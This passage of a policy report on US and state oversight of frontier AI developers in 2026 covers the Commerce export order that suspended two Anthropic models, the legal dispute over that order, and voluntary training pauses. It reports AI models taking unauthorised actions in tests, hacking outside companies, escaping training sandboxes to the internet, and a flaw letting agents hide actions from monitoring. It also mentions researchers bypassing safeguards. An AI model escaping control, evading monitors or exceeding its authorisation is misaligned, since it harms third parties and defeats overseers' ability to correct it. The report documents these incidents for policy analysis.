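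California had more leverage over OpenAI in 2025, when the company wanted to change its corporate structure. OpenAI had begun as a charity, and the attorney general oversees charitable assets in the state, so the company needed him not to object. After an investigation of a year and a half, Bonta announced in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized" and that OpenAI would stay in California. OpenAI wanted something that Bonta could refuse, as Volkswagen wanted its certificates. He lost that leverage once OpenAI had its new structure. In a complaint a year later, Bonta accused the company of consistently putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

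### The enforcers

The chance of a penalty depends on how many officials are looking, what they can see and whether their governments want them to act.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. When the Commission set it up in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff across five units, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. Only some of the units enforce the Act. The others have different jobs, such as promoting AI research and industry. The office must judge the risk assessments of companies that each employ thousands of people and can pay engineers far more than the Commission does. Its formal requests for information help offset this disadvantage, because the Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect or misleading answer.

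In the United States, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It could fine Facebook $5 billion because Facebook had broken an earlier order. A similar fine on an AI developer would therefore usually require an order and then a breach of that order, which were seven years apart in Facebook's case.

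The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Under its founding memorandum, prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges or settle. The National Law Review notes that this is not a formal approval requirement, but that it will tend to slow investigations and gives companies' lawyers another place to make their case. The department had already intervened on xAI's side in the dispute over the company's turbines, so developers may not see it as much of a threat.

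State attorneys general are the most active enforcers. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own state's court. If eight enforcers each had an independent 10% chance of winning, the probability that at least one would win would be 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. The chances are not in fact independent, because the states rely on similar evidence and legal arguments. Still, a company that faces many enforcers can't avoid a penalty by persuading just one of them. The October suits concern ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users, so they put pressure on the design of released products but have little effect on internal research.

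A coalition of attorneys general has also written to OpenAI about the July break-in, demanding transparency and saying that the company may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's complaint says that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with only published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively. If California is right, a developer can lower the chance of a penalty by withholding information, and can continue development while the dispute over documents goes on.

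California also has a financial interest in the companies it polices. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the national total, and half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Bonta sued despite this interest, but it may influence him more if he has to choose between a settlement that improves OpenAI's monitoring and an injunction that keeps its most advanced models idle for months.

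## The government order that took two models offline

On a Friday evening in June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours Anthropic had withdrawn its two newest models from every user in the world. The department relied on export law, which, unlike any AI statute, let it require a licence from one company for two named products, effective immediately. California's attorney general, by contrast, has to persuade a judge before he can change how OpenAI tests its models.

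### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to keep users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Mythos 5 was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers and had some of those safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of such a model.

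A week before the launch, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. CEPA, a think tank, says that the government had "reviewed and cleared" the model, but Anthropic claimed only that officials took part in the testing.

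*Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers then found a way around some of the safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that an American company took such a finding to senior officials. The worry was that foreign users could reach the model's full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. One official told Axios that the administration first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

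The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model inside or outside the United States unless the company got a licence. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the department gave the company 90 minutes' notice, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

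Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. It said the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later reported that several other models could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If so, the order denied foreigners something they could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an interest in minimizing the finding, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check who was right.

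After two weeks of negotiation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after it had gone offline. According to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw, Anthropic had agreed to:

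- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had also worked with the government to train an improved safety classifier, a program that blocks the behaviour Amazon's researchers had found. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* warned that the classifier might also block harmless requests.

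Anthropic no longer needed an export licence after that, but the government kept some control over Mythos 5. Only selected American organisations got access, with the government's approval, and Anthropic said it would coordinate with officials before widening the group, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### Deemed exports and hosted models

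Export law applies to some disclosures inside the country as well as to goods and technology that leave it. If a company in San Francisco gives controlled technology or source code to an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Giving it to an Indian citizen with a green card would not be an export, because permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules. A developer that wanted to keep serving Americans would therefore have to check immigration status as well as nationality.

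The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by privately informing it that one applies. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has fairly regularly sent such "is-informed" letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had not previously used one against a particular frontier model.

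For the June letter to be lawful, three things had to be true:

1. The models are items that export law covers.
2. Letting a foreign national use a model counts as exporting or releasing it.
3. The provisions cited in the letter justify a licence requirement for every foreign national in the world.

The second point is the hardest for the department. Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, so users send prompts and get answers over the internet but never receive the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department's own export bureau said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the bureau lacks that power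 now.

The department might reply that enough answers can reveal a model. Anthropic itself has complained of distillation, in which Chinese developers train their own models on its models' answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak, because the rules on deemed exports exclude the version of ordinary software that runs on a computer, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Sharing something from which technology can be extracted only slowly and incompletely therefore does not seem to count as releasing the technology.

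The other two points are also in doubt. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify the item. One of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for cutting off civilians from countries such as Canada. The other lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits better, but still leaves open whether using a model is an export.

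The government does have a case. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as physical goods. If officials fear that foreigners can gain access to dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical arguments later. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein also suggested that each answer could be controlled technology if it helped someone develop a controlled item. That would avoid the dispute over release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter controlled the models, not particular answers. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible and the facts were murky.

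The department did not need a court's approval before the order took effect. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, which makes it harder to get a ruling on whether they were lawful. Like Uber, the department used a legal grey area to act first and left its opponents to go to court, but here a government agency did so to stop a company.

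Anthropic had strong reasons not to test the department's reading of the law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a civil penalty can reach $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. A person who wilfully breaks the law can go to prison for up to 20 years. If the department counted each foreign user as one violation, 10,000 users would expose the company to $3 billion in penalties, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. Even a modest chance of losing that case, plus personal liability for executives, would outweigh a few weeks' revenue from one model.

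### How much the order could stop

The case shows that governments can act quickly on AI. The government's action took a few hours because officials could name the company and the product, and Anthropic could turn the product off. Those conditions do not always hold. Officials heard about the bypass because Fable 5 was on sale and another company had tested it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have reported the same flaw in a model that only its staff used. Anthropic also could not have recalled the models if it had published their weights, because users would have had their own copies.

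The worldwide shutdown also happened partly because Anthropic's systems could not distinguish Americans from foreigners. Export law gave the department no power to stop Americans in the United States from using Fable 5, but they lost access too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to prepare for similar orders by finding out which of their users are foreign nationals. A developer that had already verified its customers' status could keep its American business running, so it would lose less revenue under the same letter and the government would have less leverage.

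No public evidence shows that the order slowed Anthropic's training runs or internal research. The letter named two finished models and mentioned no successor. Anthropic did not report stopping or delaying any training, and it kept releasing products. Anthropic's *Newsroom* lists the launch of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, next to Fable 5's return.

The order could have slowed research indirectly by keeping foreign staff from using the new models. They had no access to Mythos 5 for 14 days, until the second letter exempted them. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 40% of Anthropic's researchers were foreign nationals and that working with an older model made them 10% slower. The company would have lost 14 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about half a day of research. If it had instead cut off all its researchers for the full 18 days, the same slowdown would have lost it 1.8 days. The percentages would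 have to be far higher for the loss to show up in any measure of how fast capabilities advance. Epoch estimates that its index rises 15 points a year, so even a complete 18-day halt across the industry would reduce that gain by only 0.7 points.

Anthropic also had to assign staff to the negotiations and the new classifier. But the shutdown freed chips that had been running Fable 5 for users, and the company could have used them for research. Nobody has published figures for either effect.

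A different order could have affected the pace of development much more. According to the Harvard Law Review, direct access to a model's weights probably does count as a release of technology. The department would therefore have a stronger legal case for barring foreign engineers from handling the weights of a model in training, and such a ban might stop a training run if those engineers were hard to replace. The legal argument is weakest for customers' use of a hosted model, which is mainly what the June order cut off, and stronger for access that directly affects how fast capabilities advance. But officials would first need to know which training runs were under way. Lutnick's second letter, which exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, also suggests that the administration did not want to interrupt the company's work.

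### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request rather than under an order. It previewed the model's abilities to the government, and on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the coming weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that day that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

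The delay apparently lasted no more than 17 days, as OpenAI seems to have released one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public by the time of the Hugging Face break-in of 9 to 13 July. As with Fable 5, there is no sign that research on the next model stopped during the delay.

The request had no legal force, but OpenAI received it while Anthropic's public model was still offline, after Anthropic had reportedly refused a request from the government. A company in that position would expect a refusal to lead to an order. OpenAI also had a reason to cooperate because it wanted a say in the "repeatable process" that officials were designing for future releases. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. If fear of an order played a part, the June letter changed the timing of both companies' releases, although it applied to only one of them.

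### The objection from unchecked discretion

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the executive can now remove a model from the market without a statute written for the purpose, a published reason, a defined threshold or a way to appeal. A president could use that power to punish a company whose chatbot he considered "too woke". Cato also worries about jawboning, in which officials get a company to agree to something "voluntarily" by hinting at consequences if it refuses. On this view, the commitments Anthropic made in June and the promises six companies made in September look less voluntary than their wording suggests.

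Cato overstates the problem when it says that a company has no way to turn to the courts because the executive doesn't have to publish its reasoning. Legion LegalTech did sue, and Bloomberg had published the letter by 16 June. But Cato's broader point about review is sound, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the statute that people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. In June, Anthropic mainly disputed the facts, but a challenger is largely left to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it judged the facts badly.

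The worry about abuse also has some basis in Anthropic's case. The company was already in court with the Department of War over its refusal to let the military use its models for fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. In February the department had designated it a supply-chain risk. Just Security reported speculation that the administration was singling the company out, and said the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat. None of this proves that the order was retaliation. The finding about Fable's safeguards came from another company, and the controls ended once Anthropic had addressed it. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether such a decision is honest or vindictive.

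Anthropic raised a different problem. It said that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow bypasses, so a standard of recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether officials will use a kill switch whenever someone finds a vulnerability. People who want to slow AI down might welcome such a standard, but the government did not apply it consistently. It never announced a rule about bypasses, and it let Fable 5 return with better safeguards that nobody claimed were perfect. Developers would learn from the case to answer officials' calls quickly, but they would learn very little about how safe a model has to be.

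Some critics of the order support government oversight. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear statutory process, an idea that several proposals for new laws share. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of oversight complains that ten days after choosing a voluntary framework, the administration used "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

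Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, sees the order's speed as a merit. In October he told The Information that export controls were a proper way to keep uncooperative AI companies in line, and that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports his version of the June events, in which Anthropic refused to pull back a model that the government knew someone had bypassed, and was under export controls within two hours. "I think you can count on this administration, this president to act with urgency," he said. His implied argument is that a dangerous model can do harm while lawyers draft a rule, so officials need a power they can use the same day.

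That is a good argument for emergency powers, but it does not explain why the standard and the reasons must stay secret. A statute could let officials suspend a model at once and require them to justify the suspension to a judge within, say, two weeks. In June, such a statute would have let the government act just as quickly and given Anthropic a hearing before Fable 5 came back. Michael also cited past limits on encryption exports as a precedent. The government largely lifted those limits in 2000, after American software firms had complained for years that foreign competitors were selling similar products.

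Michael's threat is also about cooperation, not pace. A company that reports incidents and answers officials promptly could develop more capable models as fast as it likes without giving him a reason to act. Discretionary power slows development only if the person holding it wants to slow it, and Trump has resisted calls to do so.

### What the Super Intelligence Force has published

Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Michael manages the government's relationship with AI companies and is building a system for them to report breaches, hacks and bypassed safeguards. He therefore receives a company's reports and also threatens sanctions if it does not cooperate. This gives companies a reason to report promptly, but it may also make them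 wary of what they put in a report, because they do not know what would trigger a sanction.

The force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. It also warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

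On 4 November Michael promised that the force would publish a list of all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers "in the next week or two". The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that he wanted to give the public confidence in the companies, because otherwise "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could kill the industry. A month later the list had apparently not appeared. It would be useful even without new rules. If it included export controls on hosted models, the government would have to explain publicly which uses of a model it considers exports.

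The closest substitute so far is guidance from the Justice Department, whose task force is separate from Michael's group. The guidance, issued on 3 December, explains how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials highlighted real-time monitoring, independent testing and limits on what AI agents may do. The guidance covers compliance with existing law and does not set a general technical standard, so Anthropic could not have used it in June to determine whether Fable 5 was safe enough to stay online.

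That same day, officials met the six companies behind the September accord and agreed on deadlines with them. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Officials have said they are willing to use export controls, but they have not said whether a missed deadline would count as a failure to cooperate.

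## Slowdowns that no law required

The June export order cut customers off from Fable 5 for 18 days but apparently did not affect Anthropic's training. Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed parts of their training, although no official had told them to. If developers slow down on their own whenever they need to, binding limits on pace may add little. Whether that is so depends on how much training the two companies stopped, why, and whether they would do it again if they had more to lose.

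### What stopped, and for how long

| Developer | What it held back | How long | Stated reason | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its Astra model might be "critical" for cyber risk | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Higher security standards for training | Yes |
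| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks, disclosed at the end of August | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests | Apparently |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | An agent's escape from a training run | Yes |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Since 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | Apparently not |
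| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protecting the weights and improving alignment | No |

The August pause was narrow. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products. After it restarted the large run, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Pretraining researchers worked on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work.

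Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pretraining delay on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also held back the general release of new advanced models, though it kept updating Mythos and Fable. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of one advanced model, while smaller-scale research continued. Of these steps, the delays to pretraining and internal deployment most directly affect the pace of capability development. Starting pretraining later delays everything Anthropic builds on the next model, and staff can't speed up their research as much with a new model they can't fully use.

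These slowdowns were small. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If the company had made no progress on those days, and would otherwise have advanced at Epoch's rate of 15 points a year, it would have lost about one point. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's six weeks would have meant a loss of 1.7 points. The true losses are probably smaller, since neither company stopped all its research.

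These slowdowns also have to be weighed against the rising speed of development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, which Anthropic had let examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a company working at twice its old speed lost six weeks completely, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to (2 × 46/52).

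Google, Meta and xAI did not announce any comparable halt to training, although Google and Meta had incidents of their own. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test, and that Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had got into three companies in May. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal inquired. xAI was planning more data centres at Southaven. Any of the three may have paused something quietly, since no law requires a developer to announce the start or end of a pause.

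### Alarm, liability or convenience

A company might stop training because it found something alarming, because it feared a lawsuit or a new law, or because stopping was convenient and it had little to lose. A pause caused by alarm should begin when the company finds a problem and end when it fixes it. A pause caused by fear of the law should follow subpoenas or bills and cover whatever officials are looking at. A pause of convenience should coincide with something that would have delayed the company anyway, such as late hardware.

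Alarm explains OpenAI's August pause fairly well. Right after the break-in, the company stopped research in which its models could run code or reach the internet, and reviewed each project before letting it resume, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. He wanted the field to coordinate on standards, but said OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports.

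But the law was more relevant to this decision than "unilaterally" suggests. Once a model reaches the "critical" level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, not only before release. SB 53 makes that framework binding on the company. If Astra was critical and OpenAI had trained it as before, the company might have broken that rule. The penalty would have been trivial, but a court finding against OpenAI would have been awkward when it was already under scrutiny for the break-in.

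刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business site Yicai, relays online commenters who called the pause marketing or wondered whether "safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that was going badly. It also notes that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Revenue had risen to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but the operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic was earning far more. A company that is behind has more use for an excuse, but also more to lose from a real delay. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. If that is accurate, the monitoring was more than publicity. But Altman said that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect only later releases, so it cost little revenue in the short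 run.

The September pause is the clearest case of a slowdown caused by alarm. It followed the escape of 20 September, in which a research model exploited a configuration error. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Outsiders can check part of this account because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses. The Brotli project has since published a record of the flaw and released corrected versions.

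The end of the pause is less reassuring, because OpenAI alone decided that its repairs were good enough. It had done the same in August, when it restarted its largest run 23 days before the September escape. It resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could reasonably have believed that its most advanced training was still on hold. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

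The three motives are almost impossible to separate for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, which suggests that alarm was one motive. But a model that exceeds its instructions could break into a third party's systems while working for a customer, so even a company that cared only about lawsuits and sales would have good reason to keep it off the market.

Anthropic's August pause followed two incidents that became public in late July. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, as Fortune (2026) noted in September. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, and another hacking incident just before a sale would have been expensive. The planned sale therefore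 gave Anthropic legal and commercial reasons to pause, though a company alarmed by the incidents would have paused anyway.

Anthropic's November delay is different because no incident set it off. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei ruled out even a credible concern about one, and called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This may be the most sincere pause of the year, since nobody was pressing Anthropic over a specific failure, but it could also be the most convenient. Anthropic's weights are its most valuable asset, so it had a business reason to protect them from theft whatever it thought about catastrophe. It was also installing new computing systems to protect them, and if those were not ready in November, the run might have slipped anyway. Investors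 did not seem to mind the delay. The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price movement can have many causes.

Amodei openly connected the delay to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law on frontier AI and calls Anthropic's own steps "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". The Democrats were about to take over Congress at the time. A company that expects a law benefits from showing legislators a version it can accept, even if it also believes in that version.

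Internal company records would settle much of this. Messages from before the lawyers became involved would show who asked for a stop and what they feared. Delivery dates for the new hardware would show whether Anthropic could have started in November, and logs of chip use would show whether the reserved computing power went to safety work or to other capability research. OpenAI's training results from just before the August pause would show whether the run was going badly.

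Some evidence about why Anthropic is delaying will be public. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If the company publishes its criteria beforehand, misses one, and keeps waiting while a rival launches a better model, convenience would be an unlikely reason for the delay.

Google and Meta operate under the same state laws as OpenAI and Anthropic, and their models had also hacked other companies, but neither announced a halt to training. So fear of those laws can't by itself explain the pauses. The comparison is rough, because the attack on Hugging Face was larger than the other incidents seem to have been and attracted far more attention.

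### How well developers kept earlier promises

In 2023, the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and 16 had signed by the following summer. The eight commitments included testing models before release, reporting their limits and protecting unreleased weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 53%.

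The companies did worst on protecting weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The method exaggerates this failure, because a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it also gets zero. Even so, three years after the promise, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and delayed a training run partly to protect its weights. The companies had probably left a good deal undone, and the standard had probably also risen as the models became more worth stealing.

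Other assessments are also unfavorable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by February 2025. By late 2025, 20 companies had signed and METR counted 12 published frameworks. xAI published a draft on time but missed its own deadline for the final version, which it released in August. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, had a panel of experts grade seven developers' safety practices against the panel's own standards, rather than against what each company had promised. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, and Meta and xAI each got a D.

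AI companies may be especially likely to break promises that limit how they use their computing power, and a promise to pause development is one of these. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling systems smarter than humans. It disbanded the team responsible for this research within a year, and people familiar with the work told reporters that the team had never received close to that share.

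### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop. Under its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause training of more powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It removed that promise in February 2026. Under the new version of the policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that one company could hardly meet the old policy's strictest safeguards on its own. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) mentioned this policy change when OpenAI became, perhaps, the first frontier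 developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

The argument has some merit, because if Anthropic stops for a year and its rivals don't, the frontier moves almost as fast and Anthropic has less influence over it. But this is true of every company at the frontier, so if they all accept the argument, none of them stops. It also means that the company with the most to lose from a pause judges whether its lead is large enough for one.

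California probably could not have held Anthropic to the old pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the act, and Anthropic had written a separate document for that purpose, leaving the policy voluntary. The change therefore broke no law, and Anthropic announced it publicly.

Anthropic's later conduct doesn't fit either policy neatly. In June it called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In August and November it slowed down without waiting for anyone. The November delay looks like what the company had argued against in February, except that it is short. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.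 Anthropic seems willing to give up weeks of its lead but not all of it. If so, a developer's voluntary slowdown can last only about as long as its lead.

### The White House Accord and the legislators' pact

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page and asks for four layers of checking:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from hacking systems;
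- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from both and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Each company works with its own auditor, as Business Standard notes, and nothing in the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies will help write the standards they are audited against. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’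 executive order and industry accord*.

None of the layers requires a company to slow down. An auditor might find a fault serious enough to justify a pause, but the board would decide whether to pause. OpenAI signed during its September pause, which it had begun without any accord.

The three state legislators had made a more ambitious proposal on 4 September, for an independently verified agreement on pacing. They called it a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework and, as KTVU reported, urged the developers to establish it "immediately". Such an agreement addresses the weakness in Anthropic's February argument, because a company gives up less by slowing if it knows its rivals are slowing too. Without verification, each company would have to trust rivals that gain by cheating.

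No developer has announced such a pact, and antitrust law is one obstacle. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs object only to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

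Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the suit may well fail. A signed pact with pacing terms would be much stronger evidence. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman replied that the companies don't need to wait for an exemption or legislation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He is right that companies can share many safety practices without either, but an agreement to hold back products is legally riskier. An open letter from three state legislators can't remove that risk. A state can sometimes shield a private agreement from federal antitrust law, but only if the agreement falls under a clear state policy and the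 state actively supervises it. Even the Accord's promise to meet regularly may raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Under current law, the less effective kind of voluntary slowdown is legally safer. A company may stop alone if it accepts losing its lead, but it takes a legal risk if it arranges for its rivals to stop too.

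### How much of this regulation produced

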